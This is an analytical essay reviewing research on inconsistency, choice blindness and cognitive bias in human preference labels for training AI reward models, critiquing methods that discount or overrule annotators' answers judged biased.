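After the opening message, participants rated two replies from the same model, which could be identical. Many of the 44 cases may come from such pairs. In one case, the participant thanks the model for its advice, and in another, the participant comments on people who lead insurrections. A participant is unlikely to have typed either message in two separate conversations and received the same reply word for word, so both copies probably appeared in the same turn. A score of exactly 50 also recurs in the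 published examples (100 and 50, 91 and 50), as it would if the slider started in the middle and participants left it there for the duplicate. If so, these cases are artifacts of the interface and not evidence that opinions changed over time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of her own pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, which they used to check their results. Four replies to one message make six pairs, so the opening messages of PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs. The larger pool is therefore probably made up mostly of competing replies to the same message. A 15-point difference between two such replies does not show inconsistency.

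### Similar prompts with different risks

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, keeping the topic as constant as possible while varying the risk as much as possible. One set begins with the legal steps for buying a gun and ends with smuggling. They then selected 150 prompts, with no more than two from the same set. A search for prompts on the same topic is likely to find pairs from the same set, which were deliberately written to differ in harm.

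The search found only seven pairs of prompts, and 100 annotators rated them, giving 673 pairs of ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly worse, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. In about 106 pairs of ratings, annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. These answers are sensible, but they make up 44% of the 240 pairs counted as inconsistent.

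By a stricter count, 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, and in the other 31, people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points lower. This count is a better estimate of the problem than 35.7%, though it depends on one researcher's judgment of which prompts are equivalent.

That judgment is debatable for two of the three pairs. In one pair, the first version asks how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app without exploiting its weaknesses, and the second asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated safe purpose as a reason for a lower rating. On average, people rated the two versions almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), but 22% of individuals gave them ratings more than 30 points apart. People evidently disagreed about which version was worse, or answered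 carelessly.

The other pair is about how to override safety systems in a nuclear reactor. One annotator rated the first version 100 and the second 0, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The second version mentions maximising power output, so some readers may have made the pragmatic inference that an engineer was asking, not a saboteur. The third pair is a request for public facts about executives at Goldman Sachs, which leaves less room for interpretation. Its averages were identical, and only 5% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart.

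### Why inconsistent annotators might report less harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency distorts verdicts about harm. They split the PluriHarms annotators in half by consistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

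This analysis doesn't use repeated or equivalent prompts. It uses an "inconsistency ratio", calculated for each person and theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected if she had rated the same number of random prompts

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. But someone who rates a question about gun laws at 5 and a request for smuggling advice at 95 will tend to have a higher ratio than someone who rates both at 95, and will also have a lower average. Since PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on the same themes, filtering by this ratio may remove some of the people who distinguish between them most carefully.

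The 18.6% figure also looks too high. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated verdicts by drawing five annotators at a time and calling a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Li and colleagues had aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the middle of the risk range, where a small change in the panel can change the majority verdict. To show that inconsistency matters, one would have to compare these changes with the effect of removing a random half of the annotators.

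Random responding could link inconsistency to lower ratings even if all annotators are equally permissive. Suppose half of the prompts concern weapons and deserve a rating of 90, while the other half concern office conduct and deserve 50. Annotators give these ratings when they pay attention and otherwise pick a random number from 0 to 100.

| Share of ratings given at random | Average harm rating | Inconsistency ratio |
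|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 |
| 20% | 66 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.86 |
| All | 50 | 1.00 |

As the share of random ratings grows, the ratio rises and the average falls toward the midpoint of the scale. But random responding probably doesn't account for the whole 13.2 points, because in this example the less consistent half would have to answer at random 66 percentage points more often than the other half.

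Developers could distinguish carelessness from leniency by looking at the ratings of harmless prompts. Careless annotators would rate these too high and dangerous prompts too low, while lenient annotators would give lower ratings throughout. Ghafouri and colleagues compare overall averages, which mix the two kinds of prompt.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues expected critics to attribute annotators' inconsistency to inattention. They reply that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and are reliable on clear-cut items, and that it varies with content and wording. The first point is some evidence against this explanation, though people can pass a check and lose concentration later. The second is weaker evidence because the link between inconsistency and content in PRISM comes partly from the coding rules.

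Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise. One reply is that different faults need different remedies, since a developer should discard a non-attitude (an answer with no real opinion behind it) but rewrite a confusing question. This is a good reason to investigate why a score changed, but the change alone doesn't reveal the cause.

They respond to concerns about cost by proposing to repeat 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others between each item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting by consistency improves a reward model.

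The PluriHarms data also contain evidence that the ratings aren't mostly empty. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 100 of a person's ratings and had it predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it received the group's average ratings instead. Some of this advantage may come from learning whether a person tends to use high or low numbers, but the model couldn't have learned anything useful from ratings without any stable basis.

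### Defending a choice one did not make

Another test is whether people notice when someone changes their answer. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had participants choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

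In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to preference data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

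Not everyone else was fooled. Wu had language models trace the content of each justification and then checked the results by hand.

| What the justification referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said this was not her choice | 9.0% |
| Content of the response she had chosen | 34.5% |
| Content of the rejected response on the page | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

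About a third of the justifications still fitted the original choice, and only a fifth clearly defended the wrong response. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and assumed that the website had made an error. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 9% figure is therefore a minimum for how often people noticed.

The page didn't show the two responses together, so annotators also had to remember two unfamiliar texts to notice a swap. Language models had the same difficulty when Wu falsely told them they had chosen the other response. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this claim 1.5% of the time when its original reasoning was still in view, but 51.7% of the time when its first answer had been only a letter.

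The experiment gives developers good reason to distrust written justifications as evidence of why someone chose a response. It also suggests that many preferences between such texts are weak, since people rarely protest when someone reverses them. It is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of the labels, because participants made their choices before the swap and an ordinary annotation platform would have recorded them correctly. Neither being fooled by the swap nor noticing it and staying silent changes a label, although Wu argues that both corrupt the training data equally.

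Showing people the same pair again and letting them choose afresh would test the labels, but Wu leaves this to future work. The participants' choices agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time. That is close to chance, but two people who each independently pick the better response about 67% of the time would agree just as often. The usual formula predicts low agreement between different people when responses are close in quality, so low agreement isn't evidence that any one person's preference is unstable.

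### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu also measured how much damage wrong labels do by reversing a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. He trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) on the altered data. He then measured the reward margin, which is the average gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses in a separate test set. The margin halved when he reversed 16.3% of labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. These reversals were in addition to any errors already in the dataset.

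Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, fell only slightly despite the damage. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. Wu warns that developers who monitor only accuracy would miss the problem.

The formula for annotators' choices predicts much of this. If response A leads by a fitted gap of 1, annotators choose it 73% of the time. Reversing 24% of the labels at random lowers that share to about 62% and halves the gap, but A stays ahead until half the labels are reversed. So a model with smaller margins is less confident, but it doesn't necessarily rank responses wrongly. But the trained models did make some additional mistakes. With 30% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels, and its scores depended more on the length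 of a response.

To see the practical effect, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had the reward models pick the best, and judged their picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking from many responses shrank as more labels were reversed, and it vanished at 50%, where the labels are no better than coin tosses. Wu finds it worrying that even the model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores as the number of responses grew. But this would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the first.

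When Wu reversed only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. He considers this especially dangerous because people are likely to be least sure about the pairs with small margins. But an annotator with no preference would pick the worse response only about half the time. Reversing all of these pairs is more like what happens when annotators share a misreading, such as taking "helpful" to mean "long", that determines their choice whenever two responses are otherwise similar.

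### Separating difficult items, strict annotators and noise

Repeats are more informative when combined with a model of where differences between answers come from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt one from psychological testing:

answer = true value + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + situational noise

Item difficulty covers ambiguities that mislead annotators in general. An annotator's tendency is a stable habit, such as strictness. Situational noise varies from one occasion to the next and comes from causes such as tiredness. For questions without a single right answer, Chew and colleagues add a term for how a particular person interprets a particular item.

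Suppose Ben rates a prompt about picking locks at 40 and Carla rates it at 70. If Ben rates it at 65 a week later, much of the gap was probably noise. If both give the same ratings again and Carla is also about 30 points higher on every other prompt, she is stricter. If she is higher only on prompts about locks, she interprets those prompts differently or cares more about burglary.

A developer can tell these explanations apart only if several annotators rate the same items and rate some of them more than once. If each person rates each item only once, a stable personal interpretation can't be distinguished from noise. PluriHarms has this limitation because all 100 people rated each of the 150 prompts only once. In PRISM, participants wrote their own messages, so different people rarely rated the same item.

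Chew and colleagues applied the model to a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 items and explained their labels. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without being told whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, the errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they instead counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). They conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences in interpretation.

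Four annotators are too few to establish this, since one unusually self-critical person could produce most of the variation between them. Judging whether an old explanation makes sense is also easier than labelling the item again, so the second round may understate how often people would change their answers. Chew and colleagues recommend more annotators and more repeats, and they caution that people who regularly agree may just be using the same shortcut.

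The model also cannot detect an error that everyone makes. The true value and the difficulty are both properties of the item, so ratings alone reveal only their sum. If all annotators take "harmful" to mean "offensive", their repeated answers will match, and the labels will look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks would also miss an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", and they suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the question.

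Even situational noise cancels out only if it affects annotators independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people who work under the same stressful conditions may all begin to favour the same kind of response, such as an emotionally supportive one, but they have no data on this yet. Repeating questions while the stress lasts would not reveal such a shift, but asking the same annotators again under calmer conditions might.

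## A reward model that gives less weight to answers judged biased

Consistency checks use an annotator's own answers to decide how much to trust her. A developer can also compare her answers with an outside standard, such as a law of probability. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check each choice for cognitive bias, and they give less weight to the choices it flags as possibly biased. They introduce the method with the Linda problem. They assume that bias sometimes hides people's true preferences, and they want the reward model to learn those preferences.

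### How the weights work

The reward model uses the usual formula for annotators' choices, but the rationality parameter β varies from answer to answer. A separate language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen response reflects a bias. The weight is then:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β equals 0.5, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a weight of logistic(4), or 0.982, and a choice with D = 0.9 gets a weight of logistic(−4), or 0.018.

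Each training step adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices more probable. If two responses start with equal rewards, each choice pushes those rewards apart with a strength of β/2, so the suspect choice counts about 1/55 as much as the trusted one. Suppose three annotators choose a biased response and one chooses the correct response, and the judge assigns D = 0.9 to each of the three choices and D = 0.1 to the other.

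| | Push toward biased response | Push toward correct response | Fitted gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 in favour of biased |
| β set by the judge | 0.027 | 0.491 | 3.6 in favour of correct |

With the weights applied, the one annotator who chose the correct response outvotes the three who chose the biased one. With this split, the correct response wins whenever its weight is more than three times that of the biased one.

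D depends on the chosen response as well as the question, so an answer that avoids the trap keeps its full weight. Horter and colleagues also tried weights based only on how likely the question was to provoke bias. Accuracy was then 9.4%, compared with 9.9% with β fixed. This is unsurprising, because both answers to a question received the same weight, so the majority still won.

Horter and colleagues' method gives less weight to answers judged biased but never reverses them, because β in their formula stays above zero. If all four annotators had chosen the biased response, their labels would still favour it, only more weakly. The method therefore needs someone to have given the other answer, to this question or a similar one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a weight that can also reverse a label. This weight is the probability that the label matches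 the annotator's true preference, so a label with a weight of ½ has no influence, and one below ½ counts as evidence for the other response.

### Labels made biased by construction

Horter and colleagues took two sets of multiple-choice questions written to test language models for biases and reduced each question to a "correct" and a "biased" option. They generated the labels by rule instead of recruiting annotators. In the main experiments, every training question had three labels favouring the biased option and one favouring the correct option. They trained reward models on these labels, used the reward models to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, and tested it on new questions.

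The smaller set, BRU, has 205 questions about eight biases and comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The larger set, CogBias, has 30,000 tests of 30 biases in management decisions and comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Horter and colleagues left out the tests of stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias.

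On CogBias, the model trained with varying weights chose the correct option 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model and about 2% for models trained with a fixed β. On BRU it scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for the fixed-β models. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points on this test, but the difference was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions. Training on CogBias barely changed the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

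The comparison with fixed β is less impressive than it looks, because three quarters of the labels on every question favoured the biased option. A model that learned from them faithfully would nearly always choose that option. Horter and colleagues also tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but lowering β for every label can't change which option has the majority.

The untrained model is also a poor baseline because some of the improvement over it may have come from learning the answer format. Training rewarded the model for giving a readable "A" or "B", and guessing at random between two options would score 50%. Horter and colleagues' tests with other mixtures of labels are more informative.

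| Biased labels per correct label (CogBias) | Accuracy, β fixed | Accuracy, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

In the first row, the labels on each question cancel out, so they carry no information about which option is correct. The model still reached 82.7% accuracy, nearly the same as the judge's 82.2% on a separate set of questions. It must have learned about the correct answers from the judge. As the number of biased labels grows, the judge has to separate the two options by a wider margin, and accuracy falls. Horter and colleagues didn't train a model directly on the judge's verdicts, a test that would have shown whether the simulated annotators contributed anything.

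### When the judge is wrong

The method also helped more with the types of bias that the judge detected more accurately. On the 21 types where the judge picked out the biased option more than 85% of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with fixed β. On the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

A poor judge did no further damage in these experiments, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but the models trained with fixed β were already wrong about 98% of the time and could hardly get worse. A bad judge would do more harm where most annotators are right. If three annotators choose the correct response and one chooses the biased response, a judge that mixes up the two produces the same gap of 3.6 as before, but in favour of the biased response. None of the reported experiments used labels that were mostly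 correct.

They did test random errors by adding noise to the judge's scores and recalculating the weights. On average, the weights helped more where the judge was right than they hurt where it was wrong, even when its accuracy fell to 57%. But the researchers didn't retrain the model with these weights, and random noise is a mild test because a judge that gets a whole class of questions wrong will make the same mistake every time.

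Horter and colleagues also checked the CogBias judge against known answers on 20 examples of each bias, and reversed its scores where it tended to get the direction wrong. To do the same with ordinary preference data, a developer would need a sample of correct answers for each bias and a way to tell which bias might affect each item. The BRU judge, a stronger OpenAI model, was 98% accurate and needed no such correction. That is encouraging, but a trap is probably much easier to recognise in a question modelled on a textbook problem than in two replies to a request for advice.

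### Answer keys that take sides

The experiments measure agreement with an answer key, so their results depend heavily on whether the key is right. Some of its answers are sound. For example, one of Zhong and colleagues' conjunction questions asks whether eight-letter words ending in "-ness" are more common than eight-letter words whose sixth letter is "e". Every word in the first group is also in the second, so the correct answer doesn't depend on what "probable" means. But this also makes the question a poor substitute for the Linda problem, and CogBias has no conjunction questions.

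Other BRU answers are doubtful. In one question, 35% of a technology company's employees are engineers and 65% are salespeople, and an employee has won a technology innovation competition. The keyed answer is that the winner is more likely to come from sales. That is right only if engineers are less than about 1.9 times as likely to win as salespeople (65/35). If they are three times as likely, there is a 62% chance that the winner is an engineer. In another question, a runner has failed to take the lead in several races, and the keyed answer is that his chance of leading the next one is the "same". This treats races like coin tosses, where past results don't change the odds.

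GPT-4 at first chose the engineering department. When Zhong and colleagues told it to define the base rate fallacy (ignoring how common each group is) and look for it in the decision, it switched to sales. Across the whole set, prompts that named the relevant bias raised GPT-4's agreement with the answer key from 33% to 79%. Some of this improvement is surely real, but the switch to sales shows that a warning about bias can also push a model away from a sensible answer. A judge asked to find bias may react the same way.

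CogBias has a more basic problem, because Malberg and colleagues designed most of its tests to compare two answers. In one test, a marketing manager decides what percentage of a budget to spend on a promotion. In a second version of the test, the manager must first say whether it will be more than 87%. A difference between the answers suggests anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, but neither answer is wrong by itself. Horter and colleagues needed one correct option per question, so they used the one rated least biased by Malberg and colleagues' formula.

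The key also treats some disputed cases of bias in human judgment as settled. It labels any gap between buying and selling prices as a bias, although owning something may change how much a person wants it. It does the same with different reactions to positive and negative descriptions, although a speaker's choice of words can carry information. The test for loss aversion may even label the better choice as biased. It offers a choice between a sure gain and a coin flip that either wins more than twice that amount or loses the same amount. For example, the choice could be between a sure $100 and a coin flip that wins $250 or loses $100, which averages a gain of $75. The key labels someone who consistently takes the $100 as loss averse.

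### What happens to one annotator's answer

Suppose Maya chooses between two responses to the Linda problem. One says it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, and the other says it is more probable that she is a feminist bank teller. Maya takes "probable" to mean "plausible" and picks the second. The judge recognises the conjunction fallacy and gives her choice D = 0.9, so β is 0.018. With a weight that low, the reward model treats her choice as almost random, even though she would give the same answer every time.

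Tom picks the same response because Linda fits his stereotype of a feminist, and he gets the same weight. Priya picks "bank teller" because she thinks no feminist would work in a bank, which is how some of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's participants reasoned. Her choice gets a weight of 0.982 because it matches the correct answer.

If 85 of 100 annotators answer like Maya and Tom and the other 15 like Priya, the fitted rewards imply that about 95% of reliable annotators would choose "bank teller". The result no longer reflects Maya's reading or shows the disagreement that could have prompted the developer to clarify the question.

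Other weighting methods could treat Maya differently. Liu and colleagues describe a common approach in which each annotator has her own β, which stays the same across questions. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting annotators by their own consistency, so Maya would score well when questions were repeated exactly but might lose weight if rewording a question changed her answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) combines annotators' estimated reliability with how much they agree, which would probably favour Maya because most people gave the same answer as she did. The three methods define reliability differently, and none involves asking Maya what she meant.

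### The defence from psychology

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret answers only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

This is a good defence for some questions, since many people still commit the conjunction fallacy when the wording is clear. But an experiment can show that a question often produces errors without showing which people made them. In the Linda problem, clearer wording reduced violations from about 87% to 57%. If annotators resembled those participants, roughly a third of the people whose answers the method discounts might have answered a clearer question correctly.

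The pipeline also doesn't enforce the limit that Horter and colleagues describe. The judge scores every comparison, and no step checks whether psychologists have studied that kind of question or still disagree about the results. The researchers had already chosen the biases for the two question sets, but in ordinary preference data the judge would have to identify where the psychology applies.

### When the correct answer matters more than what annotators meant

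The strongest argument for the method holds even if annotators are rational. If a user asks an assistant which of two events is more probable, the assistant should follow the laws of probability, whatever annotators took "probable" to mean. Maya's label is then bad training data even though she made no mistake. Models do make such errors. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 language models on eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8–57.3% of cases.

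This is a strong reason not to train on Maya's label as it stands. But it is a reason to trust the laws of probability, and a developer who knows the correct answer can train on that answer directly instead of collecting preferences. The method could still help find factual questions in a large set of preferences, as long as someone then checks the answers.

Intended meaning still matters for some users. A novelist who asks which version of Linda's life is more probable may well want the more believable character, and Maya's answer would suit the novelist better.

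### Google DeepMind's broader proposal

Google DeepMind has considered a more ambitious correction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists biases that could affect the people who rate AI outputs, including favouring whatever comes first or last, a tendency to agree, risk aversion, short-sightedness, and an egocentric bias that may lead raters to reward responses that share their views. The paper suggests either avoiding situations that produce extreme bias or correcting for it by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. Inverting means using a model of how people err to infer, from a person's choice, the values that probably produced it.

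Suppose raters' choices imply that response B is better than response A by 0.2, but the developer believes that B's extra length makes it seem better by 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 puts A ahead by 0.3. Horter and colleagues' method would only give less weight to the choices of B. If the developer's estimate of the bias is right, subtracting it can recover the raters' preference even when they all share the bias. But if raters wanted the extra detail, subtraction replaces a real preference with the developer's assumption.

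Shah and colleagues point out that raters in this example may be rewarding informative answers, which tend to be longer, while the reward model learns to reward length itself. Raters may also favour length for its own sake, or rely on it when they are tired. In the first case, the raters' judgments need no correction. The paper offers no test for telling these cases apart, but it describes biased decisions as ones that people would sometimes not endorse on deeper reflection. Developers can ask raters whether they endorse their judgments on reflection, for instance by explaining the conjunction rule to Maya and asking whether she wants to change her answer.

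## What must be shown before a judgment is overruled as biased

Asking Maya whether she wants to change her answer would settle only part of the case against it. A developer who overrules her on the ground that she is biased relies on five claims:

1. She understood the question.
2. Her answer expresses her judgment.
3. The norm applies to that judgment.
4. She would accept the correction, or an independent fact shows that she is wrong.
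5. The developer has the standing to overrule her.

If Maya misread the question, the developer has learned nothing about her judgment. That is a good reason to discard her answer or ask again, but not to record the opposite answer.

### Whether the answer shows a judgment

Anyone who blames an error in judgment on a misread question has to name the misreading, so that researchers can test for it. Otherwise any error could be explained away, since nobody understands a question perfectly. A misreading doesn't explain the error made by the doctors who ranked a patient's possible symptoms, because nearly all of those asked had understood the list as intended.

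Comprehension checks can help, but they miss some errors. In one experiment, Bernheim and colleagues had participants fill in a table of odds and payments for each option before choosing. The tasks without risk only required picking the larger of two fixed sums. Participants who filled in the table correctly picked the larger sum 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a mistake. But a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose tables were correct. These people leaned toward the option that required no calculation, so some may have distrusted their own arithmetic.

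A similar objection to the second claim is that every response format distorts something. But formats distort answers in different ways, so a pattern that appears in several of them probably comes from the judgment. Owners were reluctant to give up a mug both when they named a price and when they could swap it for chocolate. By contrast, the apparent optimism about rare misfortunes became apparent pessimism when researchers used the same kind of scale to ask about rare good events.

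### Which norms can show an error

Gigerenzer complains that researchers pick a convenient norm and assume it applies. His complaint is strongest when the norm concerns what people should care about. Bernheim and colleagues distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong: a person can misunderstand her options or their consequences, fail to find the best option by her own criteria, or use the wrong criteria. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove that a person's criteria are wrong.

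One example is the claim that people have too many sugary drinks because they give their health too little weight. A critic could show that these people never thought about their health, or that they hold false beliefs about the risks. Either would be a failure of understanding. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, the critic can't point to any fact they have missed.

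A developer can show that an annotator believed something false about a response, but it is much harder to show that she cared too much about warmth and too little about brevity. If she broke the conjunction rule by rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone, the error is easier to show, provided she was using "probable" in its mathematical sense.

### Why choices alone can't reveal an error

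Collecting more data on a person's behaviour does not remove the need for these arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without further assumptions, it is impossible to work out from a person's behaviour both what she wants and where she goes wrong. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value she puts on each action, and a planner, which contains all of her biases and turns those values into behaviour.

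Suppose Nina always picks response A over response B. At least three explanations fit.

| Value of A | Value of B | How Nina chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the response she values more |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the response she values less |
| 0 | 0 | She takes A whatever she values |

Watching Nina in other situations doesn't help an observer choose between the explanations, because the observer can extend each one to cover whatever she does there. The general proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour observed.

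The formula for annotators' choices has the same problem. If annotators pick A 73% of the time, the data fit a gap of 1 in favour of A with β = 1, but they fit a gap of 1 in favour of B with β = −1 equally well. A negative β describes people who tend to pick what they value less. Developers exclude this possibility by requiring β to be positive, which is sensible, but the choices provide no evidence for it.

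The second and third explanations look perverse, so one might expect a preference for simple explanations to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, so the two are about equally simple. An explanation like the third may even be simpler than a realistic account of a person. A realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (This last step rests on informal arguments, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture.)

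People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree, which seems to contradict the result. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A developer who calls an answer biased also makes such assumptions, and can't defend them by pointing to the preference data.

### Adding assumptions about how people err

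*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how assuming the wrong bias can lead a program to misread what a person wants. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, but loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributes this behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

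Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such guesses by having a neural network learn how simulated people plan. They still had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of those tasks or that the person performs close to the optimum. Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies harmed the results more than learning the biases improved them. Better networks would reduce that harm, but the assumptions would still be necessary.

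The best argument for modelling biases comes from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), which simulated people with known biases and measured how well an observer could infer their rewards. An observer who assumed that a biased person only made random mistakes sometimes did worse than one who ignored her behaviour and kept the initial guess. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias did better, even with the wrong estimate of its strength.

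A biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver merges into a lane and stays there whether or not she likes to drive fast, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays put if she prefers to go slowly, so anyone who knows she is short-sighted can tell which she prefers from what she does.

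Horter and colleagues' method can't use information about the direction of an annotator's errors, because lowering β only makes the modeled annotator more random.

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can look up what real people want. A researcher who was wrong about real participants' biases would also be wrong about their wishes, without being able to tell. The results therefore show how much a correct model of bias helps, but such a model is hard to find, as the long disputes over mugs and lotteries show.

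### Letting people correct themselves

One way to bring in outside evidence is to show people the norm and see whether they want to follow it. Researchers have done this mostly with the rules of rational choice, such as the independence rule. Suppose someone prefers $23 for certain to an 80% chance of $30, and then chooses between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. The second choice has the same two options as the first, except that each now has an 80% chance of being replaced by nothing, so the independence rule requires her to favour the $23 again. Many people switch to the $30. A defender of the rule says that the 80% chance of nothing shouldn't matter because it is the same for both options. A critic says that certainty has a value of its own, and that only the first choice offers it.

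The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" by reversing one of his own preferences. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same when given arguments about the independence rule. Some changed their minds, but violations of the rule persisted. The economists Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse obtained the same result with Savage's arguments in 2024.

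In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 participants, mostly students, six rules and asked which ones they wanted to follow. The answers could affect participants' earnings, because a rule they selected might later be used to choose a lottery for them. On average, about 85% selected each rule, and about 10% selected each of six deliberately absurd opposites, such as preferring C to A if you prefer A to B and B to C.

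Participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, about as often as those who hadn't selected it (24%). Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

| Rule the participant had selected and broken | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
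|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Choosing the same way when the question is repeated | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Choosing A over B whether or not C is available | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Preferring A to C if you prefer A to B and B to C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignoring a part that both lotteries share, whatever it is | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Taking the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 29% | 21% | 49% |
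| All absurd opposites (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as cases where participants saw their own choices as mistakes. But some participants would apparently change their choices to fit any rule. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them just as often to fit its absurd opposite.

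Participants' decisions to leave a conflict in place are no easier to interpret. The rule about preferring better chances at every prize level was the most popular of the six, and it is hard to see why anyone would want worse chances. Yet participants left nearly half of their conflicts with it in place. They probably didn't see why their choice broke the rule, or didn't think fixing it was worth the effort.

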